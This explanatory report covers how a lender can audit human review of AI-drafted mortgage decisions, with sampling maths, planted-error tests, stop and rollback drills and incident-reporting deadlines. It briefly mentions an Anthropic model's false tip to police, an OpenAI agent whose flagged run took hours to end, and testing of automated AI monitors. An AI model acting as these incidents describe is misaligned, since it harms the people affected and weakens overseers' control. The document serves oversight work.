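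The last trigger is deliberately ambiguous. Fewer changes could mean that the supplier has fixed a fault, and the lender can find out whether its reviewers are still paying attention only by testing them with known errors.

A *suspension* stops all or part of the system, and a *rollback* returns it to an earlier version. Any officer may suspend drafts for one group, but the lender should require signatures from two people without sales targets to resume them, because restarting too early can harm applicants.

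Rollback is possible only if the old version is still available. If the software company rents its model from a developer that has withdrawn the earlier version, the lender can restore its template but not the system it tested. The contract should state how long the supplier will keep the previous version available.

Neither measure corrects decisions the lender has made. Suppose a faulty update goes live on Monday morning and an officer suspends it on Thursday morning. By then the lender has made 1,500 decisions, about 150 of them for self-employed applicants. Reassessing those 150 takes 75 hours. If the record doesn't show which version produced each draft, the lender may have to reassess all 1,000 of the month's self-employed applicants, which takes 500 hours.

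Gaube and colleagues describe the same division of work in medicine. A radiologist who spots a mistake in an AI tool's reading of a scan corrects that patient's report. A clinical safety officer looks for a pattern across patients, and a governance committee may limit the tool to certain groups. The clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected conditions, informs the hospital's digital team and reports the fault to the vendor.

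### Getting findings back to the developers

The hospital or lender can easily forget to report the problem to the vendor, because it has usually solved its own problem by then. If the lender responds to Smith's mistake only by comparing incomes before each approval, the software company's other customers will all still see "pass" on the screen after the income has changed.

A useful report gives the product, model and template versions, the steps that led to the fault, and the result the lender expected. It doesn't need the borrower's name or documents, because the lender can invent an applicant with the same figures and check that the fault still appears. The software company can then turn the report into a permanent test that drafts a decision, lowers the income, and confirms that nobody can approve the old draft. It should run that test before every later release, since a developer who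 redesigns the screen in two years may not know about Smith's case.

The software company can also see patterns that no single customer can. If forty lenders each report one outdated draft, the software has a design fault, though each lender sees only an odd case. Each report therefore needs someone at the software company responsible for it and a date for a reply. The lender should pass the reply on to the officer who raised the problem, because people who never hear back tend to stop reporting.

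From December 2027, Article 26 of the AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to suspend use of a system, and to inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay, if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Some American states already set deadlines in days or hours for reporting incidents, but these apply to the largest AI developers, not to companies like the lender. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). It applies to frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and fines for a first violation can reach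 $1 million.

A wrong mortgage decision would not be a critical safety incident under either law, but their deadlines are still a useful benchmark for the lender's contract with its software company. The contract could require each side to tell the other about a serious fault within 72 hours. Anthropic took far longer than that to tell the Philadelphia police about its model's false tip.

A 72-hour limit also requires someone to be on duty at weekends. If an officer reports a fault at 5 p.m. on Friday and nobody reads the report until 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 of the 72 hours have passed.

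## How auditors test that the record is complete and the approvals happened

In July 2026 the lender hires an auditor to examine the 10,000 mortgage decisions it made in June. The auditor must check whether the record covers all of them and whether an authorised officer approved each one before it took effect. The auditor tests completeness first, because sampling the recorded decisions would not reveal any that are missing.

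### Following one case

The auditor begins with a *walkthrough*, which follows a single case from the officer's request to the letter to the applicant. The auditor picks the case, preferably one in which something changed along the way, as the income did in case M-48213. At each handover, the auditor asks what record the software makes and who could alter it.

People's descriptions of a system are often out of date, so the auditor also tests the system directly. Suppose a manager says that the loan system rejects any approval that lacks an authorisation number. The auditor enters an approval without one in the lender's test copy of the system. If the copy accepts it, only the officers' habits prevent unapproved decisions from taking effect, and the auditor will want to sample more approvals later.

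A walkthrough of one case shows the auditor how the process works, but it is very weak evidence about the other cases. Under *AS 2315*, the audit sampling standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a walkthrough like this is not sampling.

### A list the AI team does not control

Next the auditor needs a list of every decision made in June. The team that runs the AI system could supply one from the outside record, but it would omit any decisions missing from that record, which are the ones the auditor is looking for. Similarly, the PCAOB says that an auditor who suspects a company left sales out of its books should start from the shipping documents, not the recorded sales.

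The lender's loan system serves the same purpose here as the shipping documents. The auditor runs the query or watches someone run it, because a filter can remove cases without anyone noticing. For instance, a query for "current decisions" might omit those that a manager later reversed. The lending department can edit the loan system, so the auditor also compares the list with the letters the mailing contractor sent and the mortgages the payment department paid out. If case numbers run in sequence, the auditor also asks about any that are missing.

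### Sixty missing cases

The loan system lists 10,000 decisions, and the outside record has entries for 9,940 of them. The auditor examines all 60 missing cases, because anyone who wanted to hide a decision would have tried to keep it out of the record. They might turn out like this:

| Missing cases | Explanation | What the auditor does next |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | The recorder failed for 42 minutes on 17 June | Looks for the drafts in the product's own log and asks who noticed the failure |
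| 11 | Officers assessed the applications by hand, without a draft | Confirms that the product's log has no drafts for them |
| 5 | One officer worked from home, using the software company's website | Finds out who else can use that route |

If the auditor had examined only ten of the 60, they would have had a 39% chance of missing all of the last five. Those five matter most because the route they reveal is still open.

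The recorder's failure is less worrying if the lender already knew about it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), a set of checks from an industry association, has auditors verify that systems detect dropped log events and promptly alert the person responsible. If the lender's staff first heard of the failure from the auditor, the missing alert is a separate finding.

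The auditor then searches the outside record for exchanges that match no decision. Suppose there are 25. In 21, the applicant withdrew before the lender decided. The other four have a case number that does not exist in the loan system. One officer's account sent all four within ten minutes, each with an instalment of 1,400 but with monthly incomes of 3,700, 3,800, 3,900 and 4,000. The AI system recommended refusal three times and then approval, since 1,400 is exactly 35% of 4,000.

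The officer may have been curious about the limit or finding out what income a friend should claim. The auditor would look for a real application, filed in the following days, with an income of 4,000.

Auditors have to match individual cases in both searches. Comparing only the totals, 10,000 decisions and 9,965 recorded exchanges, would have shown a difference of 35, when there were 85 mismatches to explain.

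### Checking for alterations

To find out whether anyone changed the 9,940 recorded cases, the auditor recomputes their hashes and compares them with the checkpoints that the lender deposited in the outside archive in June. The auditor gets those checkpoints directly from the archive, because someone at the lender who had rewritten the record could also supply new checkpoints to match.

With one checkpoint per working day, a mismatch narrows the search to about 500 cases. The mismatch may come from a harmless change of format, but the lender has to show this by reproducing the original format and hash. The auditor should also count the checkpoints. If the archive holds 19 for 20 working days, the record for the missing day has less protection than those for the other days.

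A perfect match would not have revealed any of the 60 missing cases, which never entered the chain.

### Clocks, names, permissions and settings

The auditor compares each system's clock with a reliable time source and asks for the history of corrections. If the loan system's clock ran a few seconds slow in June, nearly every decision that month may seem to have taken effect just before its approval. A small, uniform gap like this suggests a clock error, but a single decision that took effect twenty minutes before its approval needs a different explanation.

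The names on approvals need a similar check, which the auditor can do by comparing the approvals with the personnel department's calendar. If J. Smith approved 40 drafts during a week's holiday, somebody else was using Smith's account, and the record names the wrong person even though every hash is correct. The same comparison is worth making for the accounts of people who have left the lender.

To test permissions, the auditor lists every account that can change or delete records and checks whether any belongs to the lending department or to the AI system's developers. A sample of cases would not be suitable, because the PCAOB notes that sampling generally does not apply to controls that depend mainly on separation of duties. The Cloud Security Alliance guidelines add that the lender should record each time someone views the logs, and that developers should not have standing access to users'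 logs without approval and a business reason.

The lender may also have changed what it records. Under the same guidelines, changes to the scope of logging should have a version history and formal approvals. An administrator who switched logging off for an afternoon probably would not have filed a request, so the auditor also counts the log entries for each hour of June. If the entries stop for an hour while the loan system continues to register decisions, something stopped the recorder, even if the change history lists no change.

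### A test application

The auditor can also create an event, called a *test transaction*, to see whether the record captures it, rather than rely on events that already left some trace. At 11:07 on a Tuesday, the auditor has an officer request a draft for an invented applicant with a monthly income of 4,321, an unusual figure that is easy to search for. The officer approves the draft, and the lender cancels the case before the contractor sends a letter.

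The auditor then looks for the figure, the officer's name and the right times in each system. The people who run the recorder should not know when the test will take place. If officers can reach the AI system in several ways, the auditor repeats the test from a branch, from a laptop at home and through the software company's website. The website test would have exposed the gap behind the five evening cases even if nobody had used that route in June.

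A successful test shows that the recorder worked on that Tuesday in July, but by itself is weak evidence about June. The evidence is much stronger if the settings and software have not changed since 1 June, because a program generally treats similar cases the same way. Officers are less consistent, so auditors need to test a sample of their approvals.

### Deciding what counts as an exception

A program can check every recorded case for an approval and compare the time of the approval with the time of the action. A person has to check the rest, such as whether the screenshot on file belongs to the right applicant. Before drawing a sample for these manual checks, the auditor writes down what will count as an *exception*, a case that lacks a valid approval.

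| Exception | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Approval after the action | The loan system registers the decision at 10:20 and the officer approves at 10:41 | Times in both systems, corrected for clock errors |
| Wrong person | A trainee approves alone | List of authorised officers on that date |
| Missing evidence | The screenshot is lost or shows another applicant's draft | Outside record |
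| Expired waiver | Two officers review a self-employed applicant's draft in June under a waiver that ran out on 30 April | Log of approvals and waivers |

Without such a list, the lender will have an explanation for each awkward case, and many will sound reasonable. If the screenshot for a file has vanished, a manager might say that the officer surely looked at the file. The PCAOB tells auditors that they should ordinarily count an item they cannot test as a deviation, its word for an exception.

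An expired waiver would affect all 1,000 of the month's self-employed applicants, and the auditor can identify it from a single log entry. The auditor should therefore search the log for expired waivers before sampling, rather than estimate the problem from 59 cases.

The 60 missing cases stay out of the sample. The auditor has already examined each of them and reports on them separately.

### Why 59 cases

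Suppose that 5% of the decisions lack a valid approval. A case drawn at random then has a 0.95 chance of being in order, and n cases have a chance of 0.95ⁿ of all being in order. The auditor wants a clean sample to be unlikely if things are really that bad, so this chance should be no more than 5%:

0.95ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.05) ≈ 58.4

Rounded up, that is 59 cases. If all 59 have valid approvals, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the decisions lack one. The OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), a handbook for examiners of US national banks, gives the same formula and result. The PCAOB's example uses 60.

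The size of the population barely matters. A sample of 59 would support the same statement about a year's 120,000 decisions if the auditor drew it at random from the whole year.

The statement is weaker than it sounds, because 5% of 10,000 decisions is 500 applicants a month. OCC advises a lower tolerance where exceptions could do customers more harm, and its table shows what that costs:

| Tolerated rate | Decisions per month | Sample for 95% confidence | Sample for 99% confidence |
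|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 500 | 59 | 90 |
| 3% | 300 | 99 | 152 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 | 459 |

At twenty minutes per case, 59 cases take about 20 hours and 299 take about 100. The extra 80 hours seem worthwhile for decisions about people's homes. The auditor has to choose between the two sample sizes before selecting the cases, since the OCC forbids examiners to change the tolerance or the confidence level afterwards.

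### When one case fails

If one of the 59 cases is an exception, the true rate could be as high as 7.79%, according to OCC, so the sample no longer supports the claim that the rate is below 5%. To support that claim with one exception, the auditor needs a sample of 93. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, reproduced from an accountants' guide, gives consistent figures. With one exception, its upper limit is 5.2% for 90 cases and 4.7% for 100.

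Adding 34 cases to the first sample to reach 93 gives the lender a second chance to pass. If the true rate were exactly 5%, the lender would pass in the first round 4.9% of the time and in the second another 2.6% of the time, so the risk of wrongly passing it would be about 7.5% instead of 5%. The OCC requires examiners to draw a new sample when they decide to test more items. If auditors draw a new sample of 93 only after finding exactly one exception in the first sample, the risk stays below 6%.

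Planning a sample of 93 from the start, with one exception allowed, avoids the problem and is fairer to a careful lender. If only 1% of approvals are invalid, a sample of 59 contains at least one exception 45% of the time, while the lender would fail the larger test only 24% of the time.

However many exceptions there are, the auditor has to find out why each one occurred. A lost screenshot may be an accident, but an approval backdated by twenty minutes would make the auditor doubt the other 58 approvals.

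### Errors in one team or one week

A random sample can miss a complete failure in one place. Suppose a trainee approves all 100 of the month's decisions at one branch, which make up 1% of the total. A random sample of 59 decisions has a 55% chance of including none from that branch. The auditor would then correctly report that fewer than 5% of all decisions lack a valid approval, even though no applicant at that branch received a proper review.

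The same happens over time. If officers approved drafts after the fact during one short-staffed week in August, about 2,500 of the year's 120,000 decisions would be exceptions. A sample of 59 from the whole year would contain none of them 29% of the time. An auditor who took all 59 cases from a convenient week in November would find none. For this reason, the PCAOB prefers methods that can select items from the entire period under audit.

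Dividing a sample among teams in proportion to their size can leave too few records from a small team to draw a conclusion about it. In a hypothetical example from the OCC handbook, examiners test 31 loans from three sales channels and find two exceptions, both among the five loans from the smallest channel. They can set an upper limit of 20.16% on the exception rate for all the loans together, but they can't set one for that channel, so the handbook suggests drawing a new sample from it alone.

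The auditor would need 59 cases per officer, or 295 in total, to make a separate statement about each of the lender's five officers. It takes less work to have a program first scan all the recorded decisions for late approvals, unfamiliar names and unusually fast work, sorted by officer and by week. The auditor can then examine the suspicious groups closely and sample the rest at random. Combining the results from both into a single estimate is difficult, and GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), the US government's audit guide, recommends that auditors generally consult a sampling specialist for complex statistics.

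### Gaps in the published guidance

The Cloud Security Alliance guidelines come closest to a ready-made programme for this audit because they address organisations that use other companies' AI services. They tell the auditor to sample user interactions for completeness and look for tampering or missing entries. They also call for signed approvals when someone changes an AI result for business reasons, logs that distinguish modified outputs from unmodified ones, and tamper-proof storage of logs tied to credit decisions.

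The guidelines tell auditors to sample but don't say how many cases, so one auditor could check five and another 300, and both could mark the step complete. The guidelines are also lenient in one place where PCAOB is strict. An auditor checking whether logs contain sensitive data that they shouldn't may skip the step by citing a company policy that bars auditors from reading the logs. If the lender's auditor took the same approach to approvals, any exception could go undetected because of a policy. The text also has errors. For example, the checks listed under restricting AI agents' access to tools are about users' consent and anonymisation.

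The Australian government's technical standard is shorter and leaves more to judgment. *Statement 4* lists reviewing the audit logs and keeping auditors independent among the things that end-to-end auditability "may include". A lender could use the Cloud Security Alliance's list to decide what to examine, and the older financial guidance to decide sample sizes and how to handle missing evidence.

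### Who audits, and what they may see

An auditor who reports to the head of lending would find it hard to write that that person's staff bypassed the recorder. The Cloud Security Alliance guidelines call for an independent assessment at least once a year, overseen by a board committee or similar body so that the people who manage the AI systems cannot influence it. The guidelines also advise customers against relying only on audits of their suppliers. An audit of the software company would not cover the lender's own approvals.

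An annual audit can come too late to help the people affected. Verma and colleagues point out that when an external audit happens after deployment, harm can spread before anyone corrects it. The lender's internal auditors can match the two records every month, and the outside auditor can independently repeat the matching for one of those months.

An auditor's independence is of little use without access to the records. Diakopoulos observes that an audit may need access to several organisations, because companies that deploy AI often rely on models from other developers. The lender's contract with the software company should therefore let the auditor get the product's log directly from that company. Otherwise the auditor can recover the 44 drafts from 17 June only from a copy that the lender has handled.

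Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois will require the largest AI developers to commission an annual independent audit from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later. The auditor must assess their internal controls and their compliance with the state's AI safety act. California and New York have similar AI safety laws but do not require such an audit.

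The Illinois Senate's version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets unredacted documents and must describe the methods used, any conflicts of interest and any material departures from the law. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

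The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the bill's audit provisions don't limit how many years it can keep the same firm. A firm that hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even if its fee is fixed. The developer may also restrict note-taking and copying to protect its secrets, which makes the auditor's work harder for others to repeat later.

None of this applies to a mortgage lender, but a lender could put similar terms in its own auditor's contract. The lender has less reason to restrict copying, since the auditor can keep hashes and case numbers without taking applicants' documents.

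### What a clean result means

If the auditor explains every gap, matches every hash and finds a valid approval for every item in a sample of 299, the lender can show that its record of June is very nearly complete and that officers almost always approved drafts before they took effect.

Case M-48213 would have passed the same test, because Smith's approval was valid by every definition in the auditor's table. Yet the lender granted a loan that its own rules required it to refuse. A clean result shows that the check took place, but doesn't show that it works.

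## How auditors test whether reviewers would stop an error

The lender already records how often its officers approve a draft, how long they take and how often they change one, but none of these figures gives the catch rate.

### What the ordinary figures can show

If 2% of drafts are wrong, an officer who caught every error and left correct drafts alone would approve 98% of all drafts. An officer who caught three-quarters of the errors would approve 98.5%, and one who clicked "approve" without reading would approve 100%. An approval rate of 99% could mean that an officer catches half the errors, or catches none and changes 1% of the drafts for no good reason.

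Extreme rates of changes are still useful. An officer who catches 75% of errors has about a one in 2,000 chance of changing none of 500 drafts, so when an officer changes none, someone should ask why.

| Figure | What it can flag | What it cannot show | How staff may adjust if it becomes a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | An officer who never changes anything | Whether the approved drafts were right | Send a few drafts back at random |
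| Review time | Approvals too fast for anyone to have read the file | Whether a slow officer was reading | Leave the window open |
| Override rate | A sudden fall, or one officer far from the rest | Whether the changes were improvements | Reword drafts without changing the decision |

PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) tells auditors that verifying a sign-off gives "little or no evidence by itself" about whether a review is effective. Auditors must test a control directly and may not infer that it works from the absence of errors in their other tests.

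Asking the officers doesn't help much either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They were confident even when they missed defects that gave no warning. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep only the appearance of control. Its recommendations include examining the quality of overrides. The lender can do this by rechecking the drafts its officers change, usually about 150 a month, which takes only 75 hours at half an hour each. Suppose 140 of the changes in June corrected a real error and ten spoiled a correct draft. The auditor would then know that the officers stopped 140 errors, but not how many others they approved.

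### Planting errors

In a *planted-error test*, the auditor puts drafts with known errors among the ordinary ones and counts how many the officers stop.

The auditor first chooses which kinds of error to plant, starting with the product's known faults. These should include an outdated draft like the one J. Smith approved. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on financial summaries planted with figures from an old period, year-to-date figures, another company's figures and transposed digits. Each has an equivalent in a mortgage file, such as last year's payslip or an income of 3,900 entered as 9,300.

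The test should also include missing facts, although they are harder to plant. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test with 100 errors in psychology papers. The first errors were so basic that AI models found them at once, and making better ones required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. At the lender, the auditor could remove an existing car loan from the draft's list of debts but leave it in the bank statements.

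Next, the auditor makes sure the planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. The auditor can mix the planted drafts with real wrong drafts from earlier months and give them to a few experienced officers at another branch. If these officers find the planted errors much faster than the real ones, the planted errors are too easy.

The auditor then needs to disguise the test cases by giving them ordinary case numbers, complete documents and the usual spread of loan sizes, and by submitting them at the usual times. Sixty planted errors in a month raise the share of wrong drafts from 2% to about 2.6%, which officers are unlikely to notice. The physician trials put errors in half the cases, which suits a short experiment but would soon reveal the test in daily work. The lender should tell officers that it runs such tests, but not when.

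No planted case may take effect. The safest method is to invent the applicants and have the loan system hold their decisions before a letter or payment goes out. The auditor should test this hold on one case first. If the auditor instead alters a real applicant's draft, the correct draft must go back to an officer for a proper decision. Before the test, the auditor also files a hash of the list of planted cases with an outside archive, so that nobody can later drop the embarrassing ones unnoticed.

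Finally, the auditor scores the answers. An officer who stops a draft may still replace it with another wrong decision, so detection and correct repair need separate columns. The result might look like this:

| Planted error | Cases | Stopped | Repaired correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure | 30 | 28 | 27 |
| Draft outdated by a later correction | 15 | 12 | 11 |
| Missing fact | 15 | 5 | 4 |
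| Total | 60 | 45 | 42 |

The score also has to include false alarms, which are correct drafts that officers change from right to wrong. The auditor finds these by rechecking the month's 150 changes. Ten false alarms out of 9,800 correct drafts is a rate of about 0.1%, which is too low to measure by planting a few dozen correct cases.

### How much sixty cases can show

The officers stopped 45 of 60 errors, or 75%. Another 60 cases would probably have given a slightly different figure, so the auditor reports an interval. A common method, the *Wilson interval*, gives the limits as

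(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share stopped, n is the number of planted cases, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.75 and n = 60, the limits are about 63% and 84%, so between 32 and 74 of the lender's 200 wrong drafts a month would get through.

Smaller tests give much wider intervals, even when the officers stop the same share:

| Planted cases | Stopped | 95% interval | Wrong drafts getting through, of 200 |
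|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9 | 47% to 91% | 18 to 106 |
| 20 | 15 | 53% to 89% | 22 to 94 |
| 60 | 45 | 63% to 84% | 32 to 74 |
| 240 | 180 | 69% to 80% | 40 to 62 |

With 12 cases, the auditor couldn't tell a good checkpoint from one that misses half the errors. Even a perfect score of ten out of ten gives an interval from 72% to 100%. If the 60 cases are divided among five officers, each gets only 12, so the auditor can judge the checkpoint but not the individual officers.

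The lender should set a pass mark before the test. If it can tolerate 60 wrong decisions a month, it needs a catch rate of at least 70%. The officers stopped 45 of the 60 errors in the test, but the interval for their catch rate extends down to 63%. They would have had to stop 49 to show a rate of at least 70%.

The formula also treats the planted cases as independent, which they may not be. Suppose the auditor makes 60 cases from five templates, 12 from each. An officer who knows one fault will tend to catch all its copies. If the correlation between copies is 0.1, the 60 cases carry about as much information as 29 independent ones (60 ÷ 2.1, where 2.1 = 1 + 11 × 0.1), and the interval widens to between 57% and 87%. Using more distinct errors, with fewer copies of each, would narrow it. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code reviewers, reports a planted-defect result that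 no longer held after a correction for clustering.

The mix of errors in the test can matter even more. The officers stopped 28 of 30 wrong figures but only 5 of 15 missing facts. If 50% of the lender's real errors are missing facts, 30% are wrong figures and 20% are outdated drafts, the officers would catch about 61% of real errors and miss 79 a month. That is outside the range of 32 to 74 because the interval allows only for chance, not for a badly chosen mix. The auditor should report the catch rate for each kind of error separately.

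### Airport X-ray screening

Airports have planted errors in live work for more than twenty years. In June 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration would soon use software that shows fictional guns and other threats to the staff who X-ray baggage. Officials hoped the method, called *threat image projection*, would make screeners more diligent, and the software would record their responses. British rules now provide for the method in cabin baggage screening, according to *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* by QinetiQ, a company that supports the scheme.

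The best published results come from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed almost 1.2 million projected images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The software added a fictional threat to 2.9% of bags. Screeners knew the software measured their performance. When they flagged an item, the software immediately showed whether it was fictional. If it was, they had to examine the bag again with the fictional item removed.

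Buser and colleagues checked the scores against almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with higher scores also did better in the covert tests. However, the screeners found only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the projected ones. The scores were therefore useful for ranking screeners but overstated how many real threats they would find.

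Buser and colleagues measured how many images a screener had to see before their score was reliable enough to judge them individually. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. On average, it took 125 images to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication, and 214 to reach 0.8, the minimum they recommend when a score has consequences such as compulsory retraining. The numbers rose over the years as average scores approached 90% and screeners became harder to tell apart. Scores may have risen because screeners improved or because they came to recognise the images.

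Many screeners say that some projected images look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 screeners examined 600 such images, mixed with images that contained no threat. About one in six of the airport's projected images had a visible flaw, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to the rest of the tray. Without these flaws, the detection rate would have been about one percentage point lower, whereas leaving out bags with little in them lowered it by about ten points. Auditors should therefore probably worry less about whether planted drafts look slightly unnatural than about whether they are in easy files. A wrong income is easier to spot in a file with one payslip than in one with three employers and a rental property.

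The airport results show that an organisation can plant errors for years without disrupting its work, and that scores on planted errors can predict performance on real cases. The numbers don't transfer to lending, because a screener looks for an object in a picture, while a loan officer compares documents and applies rules. Real bombs are also so rare that airports have to use fake ones, whereas the lender has 200 real errors a month to learn from.

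Nobody seems to have published an equivalent test for the people who review AI systems at the leading developers. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that outside testers have planted failures to test the automated monitors, but that no company has run or published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind them. They propose one, and note that clinical laboratories must already process samples whose results the examiner knows but the laboratory doesn't. Research on oversight in general has a similar gap. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most experiments in the field as artificial checking tasks with indirect measures.

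### Repeating the work without the AI's answer

A planted-error test covers only the errors that somebody thought of. To find others, the auditor can have a second officer redo a sample of cases without seeing the earlier answers, as in the lender's monthly monitoring. Auditors call this *re-performance*, and it is particularly important for finding missing facts. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on legal work with AI, argues that a document contains no sign of what it leaves out, so redoing the work is the only way to find an omission.

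Re-performance can also give a catch rate. The auditor knows that the officers corrected 140 real errors in June. Suppose a second officer repeats 600 of the 9,850 cases in which the first officer approved the draft, and finds three errors. That suggests about 49 missed errors among all the approved drafts, and a catch rate of 140 out of 189, or 74%. Because the estimate is based on only three errors, its 95% interval is wide, from 49% to 89%. Repeating the 600 cases takes 300 hours and rechecking the changes takes another 75, yet the estimate is less precise than the one from 60 planted errors.

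The second officer makes mistakes too. A 1% mistake rate would produce six false findings among the 600 cases, twice the number of real ones. A third person should therefore settle each disagreement without knowing who gave which answer.

The two methods work best together. Planted errors give a fairly precise catch rate for known faults, and re-performance shows which real faults the planted set left out and how common each kind is. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI research. Controlled tests measure what an organisation's oversight can do, while records of defects and when they were discovered show more directly what that oversight achieved.

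### Testing the stop and the rollback

Article 14 of the AI Act requires a way to stop a high-risk system, and the auditor has to find out whether it works and how quickly. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident that OpenAI disclosed, in which its monitoring system flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to end the run, long enough for the lender to make about 156 decisions.

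The auditor can test the stop with a drill. On an afternoon that only the auditor and one senior manager know about, the auditor reports to an officer that three drafts for self-employed applicants contain the same fault. The auditor then follows what happens:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:00 p.m. | The officer receives the report |
| 2:06 p.m. | The officer suspends drafts for self-employed applicants |
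| 2:07 p.m. | The AI system produces its last draft for this group |
| 2:31 p.m. | Another officer approves a draft that was already open |
| 5:00 p.m. | The mailing contractor sends four letters to applicants in the group |

The button worked within a minute, but the lender took three hours to stop the decisions. The drill doesn't harm these applicants, because the fault is invented and their drafts are as good as usual. The auditor should also note whether the officer acted alone or looked for a manager first, since an officer who formally has the authority may not feel free to use it.

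The drill should last long enough for the officers to do some work by hand. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, suggests that organisations be able to switch to a manual process and agree how long it must last. In an hour, five officers can complete about ten full assessments. If they struggle to finish any, they have lost skills that the lender relies on in an emergency.

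To test a rollback, the auditor has the lender restore the previous version in its test system and run 20 old applications through it. The auditor then compares the new drafts with the ones that version produced at the time, which are in the outside record. If they differ by more than the system's usual variation, the lender has not correctly restored the previous version.

### Objections to planted errors

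Employees may feel that their employer is trying to trick them. The lender can answer much of this objection by announcing the programme, explaining its purpose and agreeing the rules with staff representatives. Airport screeners know they are tested this way, and the ICO lists "mystery shopping exercises" with deliberately misleading information among its options for checking that human review is meaningful. How the lender uses the results matters more than its secrecy about the dates. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. With only 12 planted cases per officer, individual scores would depend largely on luck, so the lender should publish only the combined result and give each officer private feedback.

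Reviewing sixty planted drafts adds only four hours a month to the 667 hours officers spend on the 10,000 real ones. But building the set takes 120 hours if each convincing file takes two hours, and the lender can't reuse it for long because officers will remember the cases.

Planted errors may differ from real ones in ways that nobody notices. The auditor can ask the officers afterwards which cases looked suspicious, then compare the catch rates with and without those cases. Comparing the results with re-performance is a better check. If officers stop 75% of planted errors but re-performance suggests that they stop 50% of real ones, the planted errors are probably too easy to catch.

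The hardest objection to answer is that people become more careful when they expect a test. Pistillo and colleagues accept that planted-error tests plausibly overstate real detection for this reason. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated and still stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, so a poor result is convincing despite this effect, though a good result is less convincing. The lender can spread the planted cases over the whole year rather than one week, so that any extra care becomes part of the officers' normal work and protects real applicants too.

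Buser and colleagues describe a side effect that occurs even when a programme is permanent. Screeners who see threats only as projected images may assume that a bag is safe once the software indicates that it has added nothing. A loan officer might similarly relax after finding the day's planted error. The lender should therefore vary the number of planted cases, with none on some days and three on others, and tell officers their results at the end of the month.

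### Reporting a check that rarely catches anything

Suppose the auditor had found a valid approval for all 299 sampled decisions, but the officers had stopped only 8 of the 60 planted errors. That is 13%, with an interval from 7% to 24%, so between 152 and 186 wrong drafts a month would get through.

The auditor should state both results in plain numbers and then conclude that officers approve drafts as the manual requires, but their approval doesn't prevent most wrong decisions. If the auditor combined the results and called the checkpoint "partly effective", a reader might assume that it stops perhaps half the errors.

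The report also has to say why officers missed the errors. Under the PCAOB standard that the staff alert explains, a control is well designed if people with the necessary authority and competence, operating it as prescribed, can prevent or detect the errors. The auditor can test the design by giving the same 60 drafts to officers who haven't seen them, with the source documents on screen and as much time as they want. If they stop 50, competent people can find the errors but the lender's procedure doesn't let them, so the fault is in the design. If they also stop only eight, the more likely causes are poor training, unclear rules or planted errors that were unreasonably hard to find. If the procedure already gave the original officers the documents and enough time, and they approved the drafts without looking, the fault is in how they operated the control.

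The report should not name the officers with the lowest scores, because that would encourage the lender to replace them without changing the screen they use. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when people have the responsibility to prevent harm but not the means. If five officers all miss the same errors on the same screen, that is good evidence that they lack the means.

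The finding also affects decisions the lender has already made. If the officers were as ineffective all year as they were in the test, roughly 2,000 wrong decisions reached applicants. The lender should search first for the kinds of error the officers missed most often, using a program where possible and re-performance otherwise. Until a new test gives a better result, it should also stop telling applicants and regulators that a loan officer's review protects them from the system's mistakes.
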